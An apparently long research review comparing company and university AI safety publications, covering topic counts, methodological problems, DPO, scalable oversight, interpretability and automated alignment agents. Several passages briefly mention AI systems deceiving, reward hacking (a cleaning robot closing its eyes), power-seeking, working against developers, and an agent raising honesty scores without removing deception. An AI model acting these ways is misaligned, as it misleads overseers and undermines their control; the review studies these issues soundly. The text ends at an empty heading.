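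The most detailed conditions come from a $5 million programme on how AI affects teenagers, which is about safety broadly rather than alignment. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project. A panel of OpenAI's internal experts and advisers judges proposals partly on how well they complement the company's own research agenda, and may favour studies involving ChatGPT. These criteria give applicants a reason to adjust their questions. For example, a psychologist who had planned to compare several chatbots might study only ChatGPT.

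Another criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. Researchers must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't claim a right to block publication, although the grant agreements may contain further terms.

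Optional publication could matter even if OpenAI never objects to a paper. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of mathematicians, physicists and biologists, found that industry funding was associated with more secrecy, while collaboration with industry was associated with less. If only OpenAI sees a result, other academics may duplicate the work, as they may with a company's own unpublished research.

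## How do company and university safety papers differ?

Company safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing models, while university safety papers give more attention to ethics and bias. This is the main finding of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, in which Ilan Strauss and three colleagues compared the two groups. They also found that neither group publishes much about what happens once people use the models.

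*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* claims there is already evidence that the shift to industry has affected what safety researchers investigate. A difference in topics between company and university papers cannot show this on its own. University researchers may study bias because it has always interested them, or because companies neglect it. In the second case, company dominance would have changed what they study, even though their topics differ from the companies'.

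### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The company papers came from Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The university papers came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

To find the safety papers, they first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "evaluation", which kept about half of the papers. A language model then judged which of these really concerned safety or reliability, leaving 1,178. It also put each one into a single category:

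- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- post-deployment risks, such as addictive or manipulative behaviour

Universities contributed to 795 of the safety papers and companies to 383. When credit for each paper is divided among its authors, the totals fall to 438 and 255. By that measure, safety made up a larger share of companies' generative AI output (16.7 percent) than of universities' (12.2 percent), but universities still produced 63 percent of the safety papers.

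The row labelled "All Generative AI" in the study's tables must exclude safety papers, because its 6,104 university and 2,157 company papers reach the total of 9,439 only when safety papers are added. Including them gives 6,899 university and 2,540 company papers before adjusting for authorship, so the companies' unadjusted share of all the papers is 27 percent rather than 26.

Companies' safety papers focus mainly on alignment and testing, and work on both has grown quickly. Companies have paid little attention to policy or post-deployment risks throughout the period, and work on the safety of AI agents was absent. University papers focus far more on ethics and bias. For example, a university team might check whether a model that ranks job applicants scores women lower, while a company team might train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

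Strauss and colleagues write in one passage that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but in their abstract they make only the safer claim that company attention to bias has waned. They also argue that companies treat bias as part of a model's personality that developers can adjust before release, while academics more often treat it as a statistical error in how a model handles different groups.

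Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of them. Even after adjusting for topic, company papers had up to a 9 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with about 2 percent or less for university papers.

### Problems with the comparison

Adding OpenAI's missing paper on following instructions would widen the companies' lead in alignment citations but hardly change the number of papers on each topic. Paper counts are the better guide to what researchers chose to study.

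A less obvious problem is that Strauss and colleagues didn't find papers the same way for every institution. For most, they included only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". For OpenAI and Anthropic, they also collected research, including blog posts, from the companies' websites and counted all of it as generative AI. Some of this research came from a dataset that Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had assembled for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Adding papers from a study of safety research probably raised the share of the companies' papers that were about safety, and the universities' list had no similar addition.

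OpenAI and Anthropic had 126 of the companies' 1,527 papers. If two-thirds of those 126 were about safety, then about 12 percent of the other three companies' papers would be too, the same share as at the universities.

The automatic sorting is also hard to check. The study names the language model as o3-mini in some places, 4o-mini in one and o4-mini in another, and it reports no comparison with human judgements. The model was given only titles and abstracts and had to choose one category for each paper. If a company team called its work "an evaluation of fairness" and a university team called similar work "measuring bias", the two papers could end up in different categories. Some of the difference between companies and universities may therefore come from vocabulary.

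All six universities are leading American institutions. They may resemble companies more than most universities do, since Ahmed and Wahed found that before 2020, lower-ranked universities focused more on older methods. A broader sample might show a larger or different kind of difference in safety topics.

### Research on models in use

Strauss and colleagues also searched all 9,439 papers for words connected with eight high-risk uses and effects of AI. These words appeared in 6 percent of university papers (217) and 4 percent of company papers (67).

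Across all subjects, the universities wrote 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, a ratio of 2.34 to 1. The last column below shows each subject's ratio divided by 2.34. A figure above 1 means the subject took up a larger share of university papers than of company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio | Compared with all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
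| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Behavioural risks | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Some figures in the study's text differ from those in its table. The text puts the usual ratio at 2.5, with the gap widening to "3 or 5 times" for misinformation and medicine, and gives 57 university papers on medicine where the table has 53.

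Universities clearly wrote relatively more about medicine and misinformation, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the companies had few papers. If the counts varied like random draws, the figure of 2.5 for medicine would have a 95 percent range of about 1.2 to 5. Companies wrote relatively more about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, perhaps because customers notice them. Companies and universities differed little on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion.

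The keywords are a crude way to find research on harm. The medical keywords were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers also counted as safety research. Many of the rest probably described a new use for a model, such as summarising hospital notes, without studying what could go wrong.

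The keywords also don't show whether a paper studied a model in real use. For example, a researcher can test how well a model answers clinicians' questions without involving any patients. Strauss and colleagues tried to measure real use separately for papers about testing by asking two language models to sort them. Only about 15 to 35 percent of these papers dealt substantively with real use, and the share was apparently similar for companies and universities. This estimate is rough because both models initially left many papers unclassified.

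The shortage of post-deployment research is therefore mostly common to both groups, but probably for different reasons. Companies have records of users' conversations, reports of failures and the results of internal tests, but publishing evidence of harm could put off customers or help someone suing them. Academics are freer to publish but usually lack these records. They can study incidents reported in the press or the few public collections of conversations, but these may not represent ordinary use.

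Suppose a university psychologist wants to know whether people become more isolated after months of talking to a chatbot. She can recruit volunteers and pay them to keep a diary, but this is slow and may change how they behave. The company that runs the chatbot could compare thousands of existing users within days. If she gives up the project, there is very little published company research to take its place.

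Companies publish some post-deployment work. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that analyses conversations with its model Claude while protecting users' privacy. But Strauss and colleagues say Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app and leaves out businesses that build products on Claude. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, two of which were about Google's advertisements.

### Profit and ideology as explanations

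Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology, by which they mean a focus on unlikely but catastrophic futures in which the model itself is the source of danger. They argue that this outlook shaped company research first and then spread to universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

Their evidence for this is a set of examples. OpenAI's early publications considered how people might misuse its models after release, and the company later focused more on existential risks and profitable products. These examples fit either explanation, but researchers may also simply have become more worried about what models could do as the models became more capable.

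The paper counts could provide a partial test. If the outlook spread through Berkeley and Stanford, they should have moved towards alignment earlier or further than the other four universities. If the outlook mattered more than profit, Anthropic's topics should differ from those of Microsoft and Meta, which also sell or promote AI products but have weaker links to the movement concerned with existential risk. Strauss and colleagues report figures for each institution but don't make these comparisons.

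### What three companies published on large-scale risks

Delaney and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller set of papers to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. Each paper had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author from one of the companies.

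They found 80 papers, read the titles and abstracts, and put each one into the best-fitting of 11 categories, using a language model to check their decisions. A web summary, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives the total as 61. That figure predates the correction of a programming error that had excluded some relevant papers. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published the study.)

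The last column of the table gives their forecast for company research over the next few years.

| Area | Papers | Aim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Improve RLHF, especially for tasks that people find hard to judge | Stay active |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Turn a network's weights into concepts people can understand | Stay active |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Stay active |
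| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | Stay active |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire power or resources | Grow if models show it |
| Honesty | 3 | Make models' answers and explanations truthful | Grow |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | Grow |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find alternatives to deep learning that are easier to prove safe | Stay neglected |
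| Model organisms | 1 | Train a small model to show a fault, then test remedies on it | Stay neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | Stay neglected |
| Control | 0 | Limit what a model can do even if it works against its developer | Grow if others show promise |

Human feedback accounts for 39 percent of the papers and interpretability for 24 percent. Delaney and colleagues' definition of safety helps explain why these categories differ so much from those in the comparison with universities. They left out ethics and bias except where they bore on large-scale risks. They also excluded research on systems already in use, so their results can't show that companies neglect it. Because they didn't count university papers, the results also can't show that academics chose differently.

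Some company work is also missing from the table. The clearest case is multi-agent safety, where the count is zero even though DeepMind has a team working on game theory and interactions between agents. Its researchers helped create Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. The relevant papers didn't meet the search criteria, for example because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

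### Why companies might neglect a safety problem

To make their forecasts, Delaney and colleagues considered whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

Companies have good reason to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer or produce illegal content, and much more likely to do what the user asked. They have less reason to work on speculative methods in the same area, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue about an answer and a person decides which is right. Debate won't improve next year's chatbot, though it might eventually help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

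Companies have more mixed incentives to study interpretability. Customers may never notice it, but good papers help a company recruit technical staff, and understanding a model could help engineers improve it. Companies might also fear that progress would encourage governments to require explanations of a model's decisions. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so its history and values may explain their number better than incentives all three companies share.

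Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability may also suit universities well, because researchers can make progress without the largest models and can easily publish the results. A topic's popularity with companies is therefore not necessarily a reason for academics to leave it to them. The same applies to safety evaluations, because a company has reason to develop tests but also to make them easy to pass.

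Model organisms are much less attractive to a company. If it trains a small model to deceive people and finds that standard safety training doesn't remove the deception, the result could be scientifically valuable, but publishing it might alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If one of the company's products later deceived someone, a court could also treat the paper as evidence that the company had known about the danger. Because the small model is simpler than the company's products, the work is unlikely to improve them.

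Companies have less reason to prevent multi-agent safety problems when it is unclear who is responsible. For example, if shopping agents from three companies together push up prices, it may be hard to say which company is at fault. This incentive could change as agents become more common, because companies still want their agents to work well with others. Safety by design could take many years and might require companies to give up the deep learning methods that made their products successful.

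These forecasts depend on judgement. Delaney and colleagues didn't interview the companies or try to measure the incentives. They also left out the values of the companies' staff. Those values could matter a great deal for research on model organisms, since Anthropic researchers pioneered it and might continue it against the company's commercial interest.

Later evidence supports the forecast about multi-agent safety, at least over a short period. Strauss and colleagues' data run eight months longer and cover two more companies, but still show hardly any company work on the safety of AI agents, a category that includes interactions between agents. This suggests that companies had not filled the multi-agent gap by March 2025, though the search may have missed some papers because of the same problems. Checking the forecasts for model organisms and safety by design would require sorting newer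 company papers into the same 11 categories.

### Safety research before ChatGPT

Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm a shift in emphasis that two earlier studies found, one by Delaney and colleagues and the other by Toner and Acharya (2022), *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Toner and Acharya compared countries and regions rather than companies and universities. Neither study can confirm a difference between the two sectors.

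Toner and Acharya's paper is still useful as a record of AI safety research before chatbots. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and used its Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. They began with 42 clusters that contained enough safety keywords and were mostly about AI. After reading titles and then samples of abstracts, they kept eight, with 15,197 papers.

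Three clusters, with 6,154 papers, dealt with robustness. Most of this work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to see. Two clusters, with 5,004 papers, dealt with interpretability. The remaining 4,039 papers were in three clusters on reward learning, where a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of being given a fixed formula. Much of that research involved robots, and Toner and Acharya doubted that all of it was motivated by safety.

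The eight clusters held less than 1 percent of the papers in all AI clusters. This share is only a rough guide to the size of the safety field, since the eight clusters included some irrelevant papers and missed safety work elsewhere. In particular, papers on reward learning that used deep reinforcement learning might have been in a general cluster on that method.

The study also gives a possible example of regulation influencing what academics study. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability research, but not in robustness research. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have contributed, because researchers expected it to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

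*The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives a later estimate of about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, based on a tool called the Research Almanac. American universities and companies led the field. ETO's notable research clusters from the Map of Science include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Toner and Acharya had not searched for.

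Any comparison between companies and universities depends on what counts as safety research. Universities are strong in fairness research, so including it raises their share. If Strauss and colleagues had left out ethics and bias, the universities' safety share would have fallen further behind the companies' share.

### Conference papers up to 2025

Safety research has grown quickly at conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The share of papers mainly about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when safety overtook ethics. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to almost 1,300 a year.

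Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which is close to the companies' usual agenda. They did not separate company papers from university papers. But most papers at leading AI conferences had no company author even in 2020, so academics probably wrote much of the new safety research. If so, academics have moved towards topics that companies favour, though this would not show that companies caused the move.

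Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of this difference arises because Silva and Oduro classified work on discrimination, privacy and unfair burdens as ethics. Of the safety papers, 94 percent relied on automated measurements. These are much easier to obtain than evidence from people affected by a system, and a university group can often produce them with a few GPUs and a public model.

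Silva and Oduro also cite work by Roytburg and Miller, who used co-authorship networks to study the separation between safety and ethics researchers. This separation may be another reason company and university papers differ. If companies hire mainly from the safety community, their papers will contain little ethics research even if no manager discourages it. One could test this by comparing the topics of safety researchers at companies with those of their former co-authors who stayed at universities.

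In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found that company priorities and published research were more similar than different. They looked for topics in the technical reports and other documentation of seven model families from 2022 to 2025, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They then searched for the same topics in papers from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences.

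Discrimination and false information were prominent in both. So were malicious uses and harmful content, though fewer conference papers covered them. Addiction and the loss of skills through relying on AI received very little attention in either. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Two papers in the study were about addiction, and none were about the loss of skills.

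Discrimination is prominent in company documents, even though Strauss and colleagues found that companies have largely stopped studying bias. Their study excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's testing and risks. A company can test every model for discrimination and report the results there while publishing few papers on the subject. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of a company's concern about bias, though such tests may do little to advance research on it.

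Chalkidis and Søgaard's comparison has limits. They counted a topic if a company's documents discussed it, even if the company did nothing about it. The conference papers also included work by company researchers, which would make them look more like the company documents.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the shared priorities, and acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. One is that industry has captured academic research, so academics follow companies to examine or improve the companies' models. Two others, regulation and commercial incentives, apply mainly to companies. The remaining two could affect academics even without company influence: some harms are easier to identify than others, and researchers under pressure to publish tend to choose problems where they can make quick progress. For example, a program can check thousands of answers for insults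 in an afternoon, but finding out whether a chatbot has weakened someone's memory could take years.

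## Which alignment questions do academics leave to companies?

Academics mostly leave two alignment questions to companies: how to collect human feedback on the scale of a commercial product, and how to make the largest training runs safer from the start. They still work on interpretability and on supervising models that outperform their supervisors. What academics say about their choices can help explain why a question is missing from university research, which paper counts cannot do.

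### What researchers say about company influence

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed language technology researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The survey analysed answers from 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences and journals, about 5 percent of those eligible. Of the 327, 73 percent worked in academia and 58 percent lived in the United States.

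Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, but had no neutral option. Among those who took a side, 74 percent agreed that "private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field". The figure was 82 percent in academia and 58 percent in industry, so a sample split evenly between the two would still have produced about 70 percent. Similarly, 72 percent agreed that the field currently "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other.

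An academic can disapprove of company influence without giving way to it, and the survey had no statement about whether respondents had dropped a topic because of a company. But its results suggest one way topics could disappear. Respondents guessed that only 58 percent of their colleagues would say the field focused too much on scale. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important if she expects reviewers not to value it. This could happen even if she is wrong about the reviewers.

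Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language technology researchers, 69 percent of them academics, between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). They asked each person to compare the field at the start of their career with the field at the time of the interview, and then to discuss what had changed in between.

Many felt that academics could no longer build large systems and would have to work on top of models they could not reproduce. One complained that researchers crowd into a single approach until "everything else gets abandoned". This complaint was about a fashionable method, so it is evidence that researchers abandon other work, not that they leave it to companies. Others blamed reviewers who punish unusual work, or blamed shared software that makes some experiments much easier than others.

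The interviewees also described a cycle in which researchers respond to a breakthrough by rushing to apply the new method to every task they can find. When the easy results run out, more of them study its flaws, including bias, inefficiency and the difficulty of understanding how it works. Academics may therefore have moved into interpretability partly because the field had reached that stage.

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and all the academics among them worked at research-intensive universities. The interviews therefore left out people who gave up on the field early or who work where computing power is scarcest, and these people may be the most likely to have abandoned a question.

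Newer surveys don't fill this gap. The AI researchers' association AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, 67 percent of them academics, for a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. In the part on ethics and safety, 58 percent named a lack of resources for ethics research as a concern. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and the published percentages suggest that only about 140 to 160 people answered this part. The panel asks but doesn't answer whether academics need much larger computing budgets and whether partnerships with companies would create too large a conflict of interest. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on discussions with AI researchers in early 2025, but it presents its authors' views rather than the participants'.

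### Thirteen strategies for academics

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) offers 13 strategies to academics who feel they cannot keep up with companies. It compares an academic whose topic has just attracted DeepMind or OpenAI to the owner of a small-town shop when Walmart opens next door. This is about as close as the literature comes to stating why academics leave questions to companies.

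One strategy is to compete with the companies directly. Togelius and Yannakakis give the example of an OpenAI agent that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. Its training took nine days on 720 GPUs, which they price at a few hundred thousand dollars. An academic with $50,000 for cloud computing could not afford one such run, let alone the failed attempts before it. Staffing is also a problem, because a large project needs many people to work on one paper for months, while each doctoral student needs several papers as first author.

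Most of the other strategies involve studying a different question or studying the same one more cheaply. Academics can analyse published models instead of building new ones, or work on toy problems, small models and subjects that few people care about yet. They can also do research that would embarrass a company, such as work on model organisms of misalignment, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect for that reason. Finally, they can give up on influential work and publish on minor technical details.

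*Choose Your Weapon* is advice, so it doesn't show how many academics followed any of these strategies. Its examples come largely from AI for video games. Both professors built their careers in that niche, and they acknowledge that they have the security of tenure. There seems to be no published rebuttal, though a limited search could easily have missed one.

### Changing the first training run

Developers could make a model safer during pre-training, for example by removing weapon-making instructions from its data. This might work better than teaching a finished model to refuse, because the model would never learn the dangerous material.

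The main resource these experiments need is compute. A fair experiment needs at least two runs, one with the change and one without. At the speeds assumed earlier, one comparison using the Pythia model with 1 billion weights would take 88 days on four A100s. Doing each run three times, to check that the result isn't due to chance, would take nearly nine months.

Academics still publish on the question using small models. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), led from Carnegie Mellon University, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on data in which harmful text had been filtered and rewritten and examples of refusals added. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, and scores on general tests did not drop. Larger academic experiments tend to have partners. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered information about biological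 threats out of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion weights. The project was a collaboration between the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and academics at Oxford.

Academics therefore study this question on small models and leave the largest ones to companies. Loss of interest doesn't appear to be the reason, since they could not have run experiments on the largest models even if companies had ignored the subject. This division of work goes badly when companies keep their results secret, because academics cannot find out whether a method that works on a model with 1.7 billion weights also works on one a hundred times larger.

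### Human feedback on a commercial scale

RLHF at a leading company depends on thousands of people to judge a model's answers. The AAAI panel calls the cost of employing them a major bottleneck. Meta collected more than a million comparisons of paired answers for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. At an assumed price of $2 each, the comparisons would have cost over $2 million, twice the largest grant in OpenAI's programme on teenagers. Companies with popular chatbots can also collect ratings from their users for almost nothing.

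Companies publish some of their methods and a few of their datasets, but academics rarely collect human feedback on the scale that companies do, so many have looked for substitutes. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built AlpacaFarm, which uses language models to imitate human judges at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. A student can use it to compare several training methods in a few days, but not to learn how real users differ from the imitation, such as whether elderly people want different answers from those that a company's model prefers.

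Academics have largely left collecting feedback to companies, but they do develop methods for learning from it, and one of the most widely used came from a university.

### The counter-example from Stanford

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in a paper of the same name. The usual form of RLHF has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
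2. People choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give a higher score to the answer that people chose.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the reference model.

DPO keeps the fine-tuning but replaces the other two steps with one. It relies on a known result about the last step. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

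π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) ÷ *Z*(*x*),

where π_ref is the reference model and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + *β* log *Z*(*x*).

Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Fortunately, nobody has to. RLHF usually assumes that the chance of people preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). Both answers respond to the same question, so *Z*(*x*) cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on the language model and the reference model. Developers can then train the language model directly on people's choices by minimising

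−log σ(*β* log[π(*A*)/π_ref(*A*)] − *β* log[π(*B*)/π_ref(*B*)]),

where *A* is the answer that people preferred.

Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer, *A*, twice as likely as under the reference model and the other answer half as likely. The difference in reward is 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or about 0.14. The model then implies a 53.5 percent chance that people prefer *A*, up from 50 percent at the start, and further training pushes it higher.

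DPO saves memory as well as effort. Training all of a network's weights takes roughly 16 bytes per weight with common software, while only running the network takes about 2. For a model with 7 billion weights, DPO needs 112 gigabytes for the model in training and 14 for the reference model, or 126 in total. The usual method also runs a reward model and trains another network to predict future reward, which brings the total to 252 gigabytes if those are the same size. Four of the smaller A100s, with 40 gigabytes each, hold 160, enough for DPO but not for the usual method unless its memory use is reduced. DPO also has fewer settings to adjust and does not require generating new answers during training, which is slow.

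Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion weights. In a test of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for summaries from the usual form of RLHF. Meta later used DPO to train its Llama 3 models. DPO made post-training cheaper, but a team led from Tsinghua University found in 2024 that carefully tuned reinforcement learning could still do better, especially on difficult programming problems.

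The human judgements in the Stanford experiments came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. Academics could improve the algorithm using a few chips because companies had already paid for the feedback.

### Supervising a stronger model

People may soon have to supervise models whose work they cannot check, such as proofs that no human reviewer can follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published prominent work on this problem, known as scalable oversight. Some experiments in this area need very capable models, but others mainly need a good design and patient volunteers.

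In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), mostly at New York University, studied the problem without a superhuman model. They asked people to judge answers to questions about a story they had not read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judges short quotations. The judges chose correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

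The debaters knew more than the judges but were not more intelligent, so the result may not apply to a model that can invent arguments no person would think of. Even so, academics are pursuing this question. They can also work on its theory, and OpenAI's donation to the Alignment Project helps pay for that work.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research needs access to a model's weights but usually only a few GPUs. Universities publish a great deal of it, as does Anthropic. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 31 percent of respondents listed interpretability and analysis among their recent subjects, making it the second most common choice after machine learning for language. Togelius and Yannakakis recommend analysing published models partly because so little is understood about them.

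In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion looked for where a language model stores a fact. They disrupted the model's processing of a name, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which part recovered the right answer. Next, they changed a few weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences they had not used for the edit. A team from the University of North Carolina and Google later found that the best place to edit a fact was often not where this method had located it. Both teams used models whose weights anyone could download.

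Academics are pursuing interpretability even though companies are too, and despite doubts about its progress. Between 37 and 50 percent of respondents to the 2022 survey thought that most recent research on interpreting black-box models was on the wrong track. The main work academics leave to companies is studying the internals of closed models, which only the developers can access.

### What the priority lists ask for

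In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Their report, the *Singapore Consensus*, groups these into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Academics are very active in assessing risks, including through model testing. They also help develop methods, such as DPO, for building safer systems. They do much less work on monitoring deployed systems, for which companies hold most of the records.

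Cost doesn't explain every gap. The AAAI panel's open questions include how an AI system should take everyone's interests into account, whether it should help people who want to harm others, and who is responsible when a system combines parts from several makers. A philosopher or lawyer could work on any of these without a GPU. Yet Silva and Oduro found that few conference papers on safety mention direct harms to society. Academics seem to neglect some priorities because those topics are hard to measure or to publish on at AI conferences, regardless of what companies do.

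### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents that do alignment research could give academics a new reason to defer to companies. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude models worked on scalable oversight by trying to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that in seven days, human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could reach with perfect training. Nine copies of Claude closed 97 percent of it in five days. If the weak model scored 60 percent and the strong model could reach 80 percent, the humans' result would be a score of 64.6 percent and Claude's would be 79.4 percent.

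In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the safety scores without making the models less capable. On deception, it closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The best fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

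A doctoral student might reasonably hesitate to spend three years on a fix that an agent could find in a week. But Anthropic, which sells the agents, chose the tasks and ran the comparison. Each task had a score that Claude could improve by trial and error, and many alignment questions have no such score. An agent might raise a model's honesty score without removing the model's tendency to deceive in situations the test doesn't cover. Someone also has to decide which failures matter and whether the test measures them.

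The low price may even help universities. Jengar puts the cost of the April experiment at about $18,000, slightly less than the price of one A100 GPU in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released the code for an earlier agent that reduces flattery, political bias and some kinds of jailbreak. An academic group could use such agents to run experiments that it lacks the staff for, although it would depend on a company for the underlying model.

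Some academics are testing what agents can do in their own subjects. In *Where we're at* (May 2026), Togelius described asking Claude to invent, carry out and write up a study in the style of his papers with Yannakakis. If agents can do such work well, the niches that he and Yannakakis recommended in 2023 may offer less protection than they hoped. So far there is no good evidence that academics have dropped an alignment question because an agent could answer it.

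## What happened to safety research on deep reinforcement learning?

Safety research on deep reinforcement learning is a good test of whether academics abandon a subject when companies lose interest in it. Companies led much of this research from about 2016 to 2021, then turned to language models. Academics made the same shift on some problems but not on others. Since 2025, researchers have been studying the old problems again in agents built on language models.

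### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways that learning by trial and error could go wrong for a robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to inspect every job, so the robot learns from cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
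- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to matter more because reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were acting with less human control. They also wanted to focus on problems relevant to the most advanced systems of the day, which tied their agenda to whatever the leading laboratories were building.

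Side effects are hard to prevent because a designer cannot list everything a robot should leave alone. Penalising every change to the room doesn't work either, since the robot would then try to stop people from changing it. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

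### Testing agents on a grid

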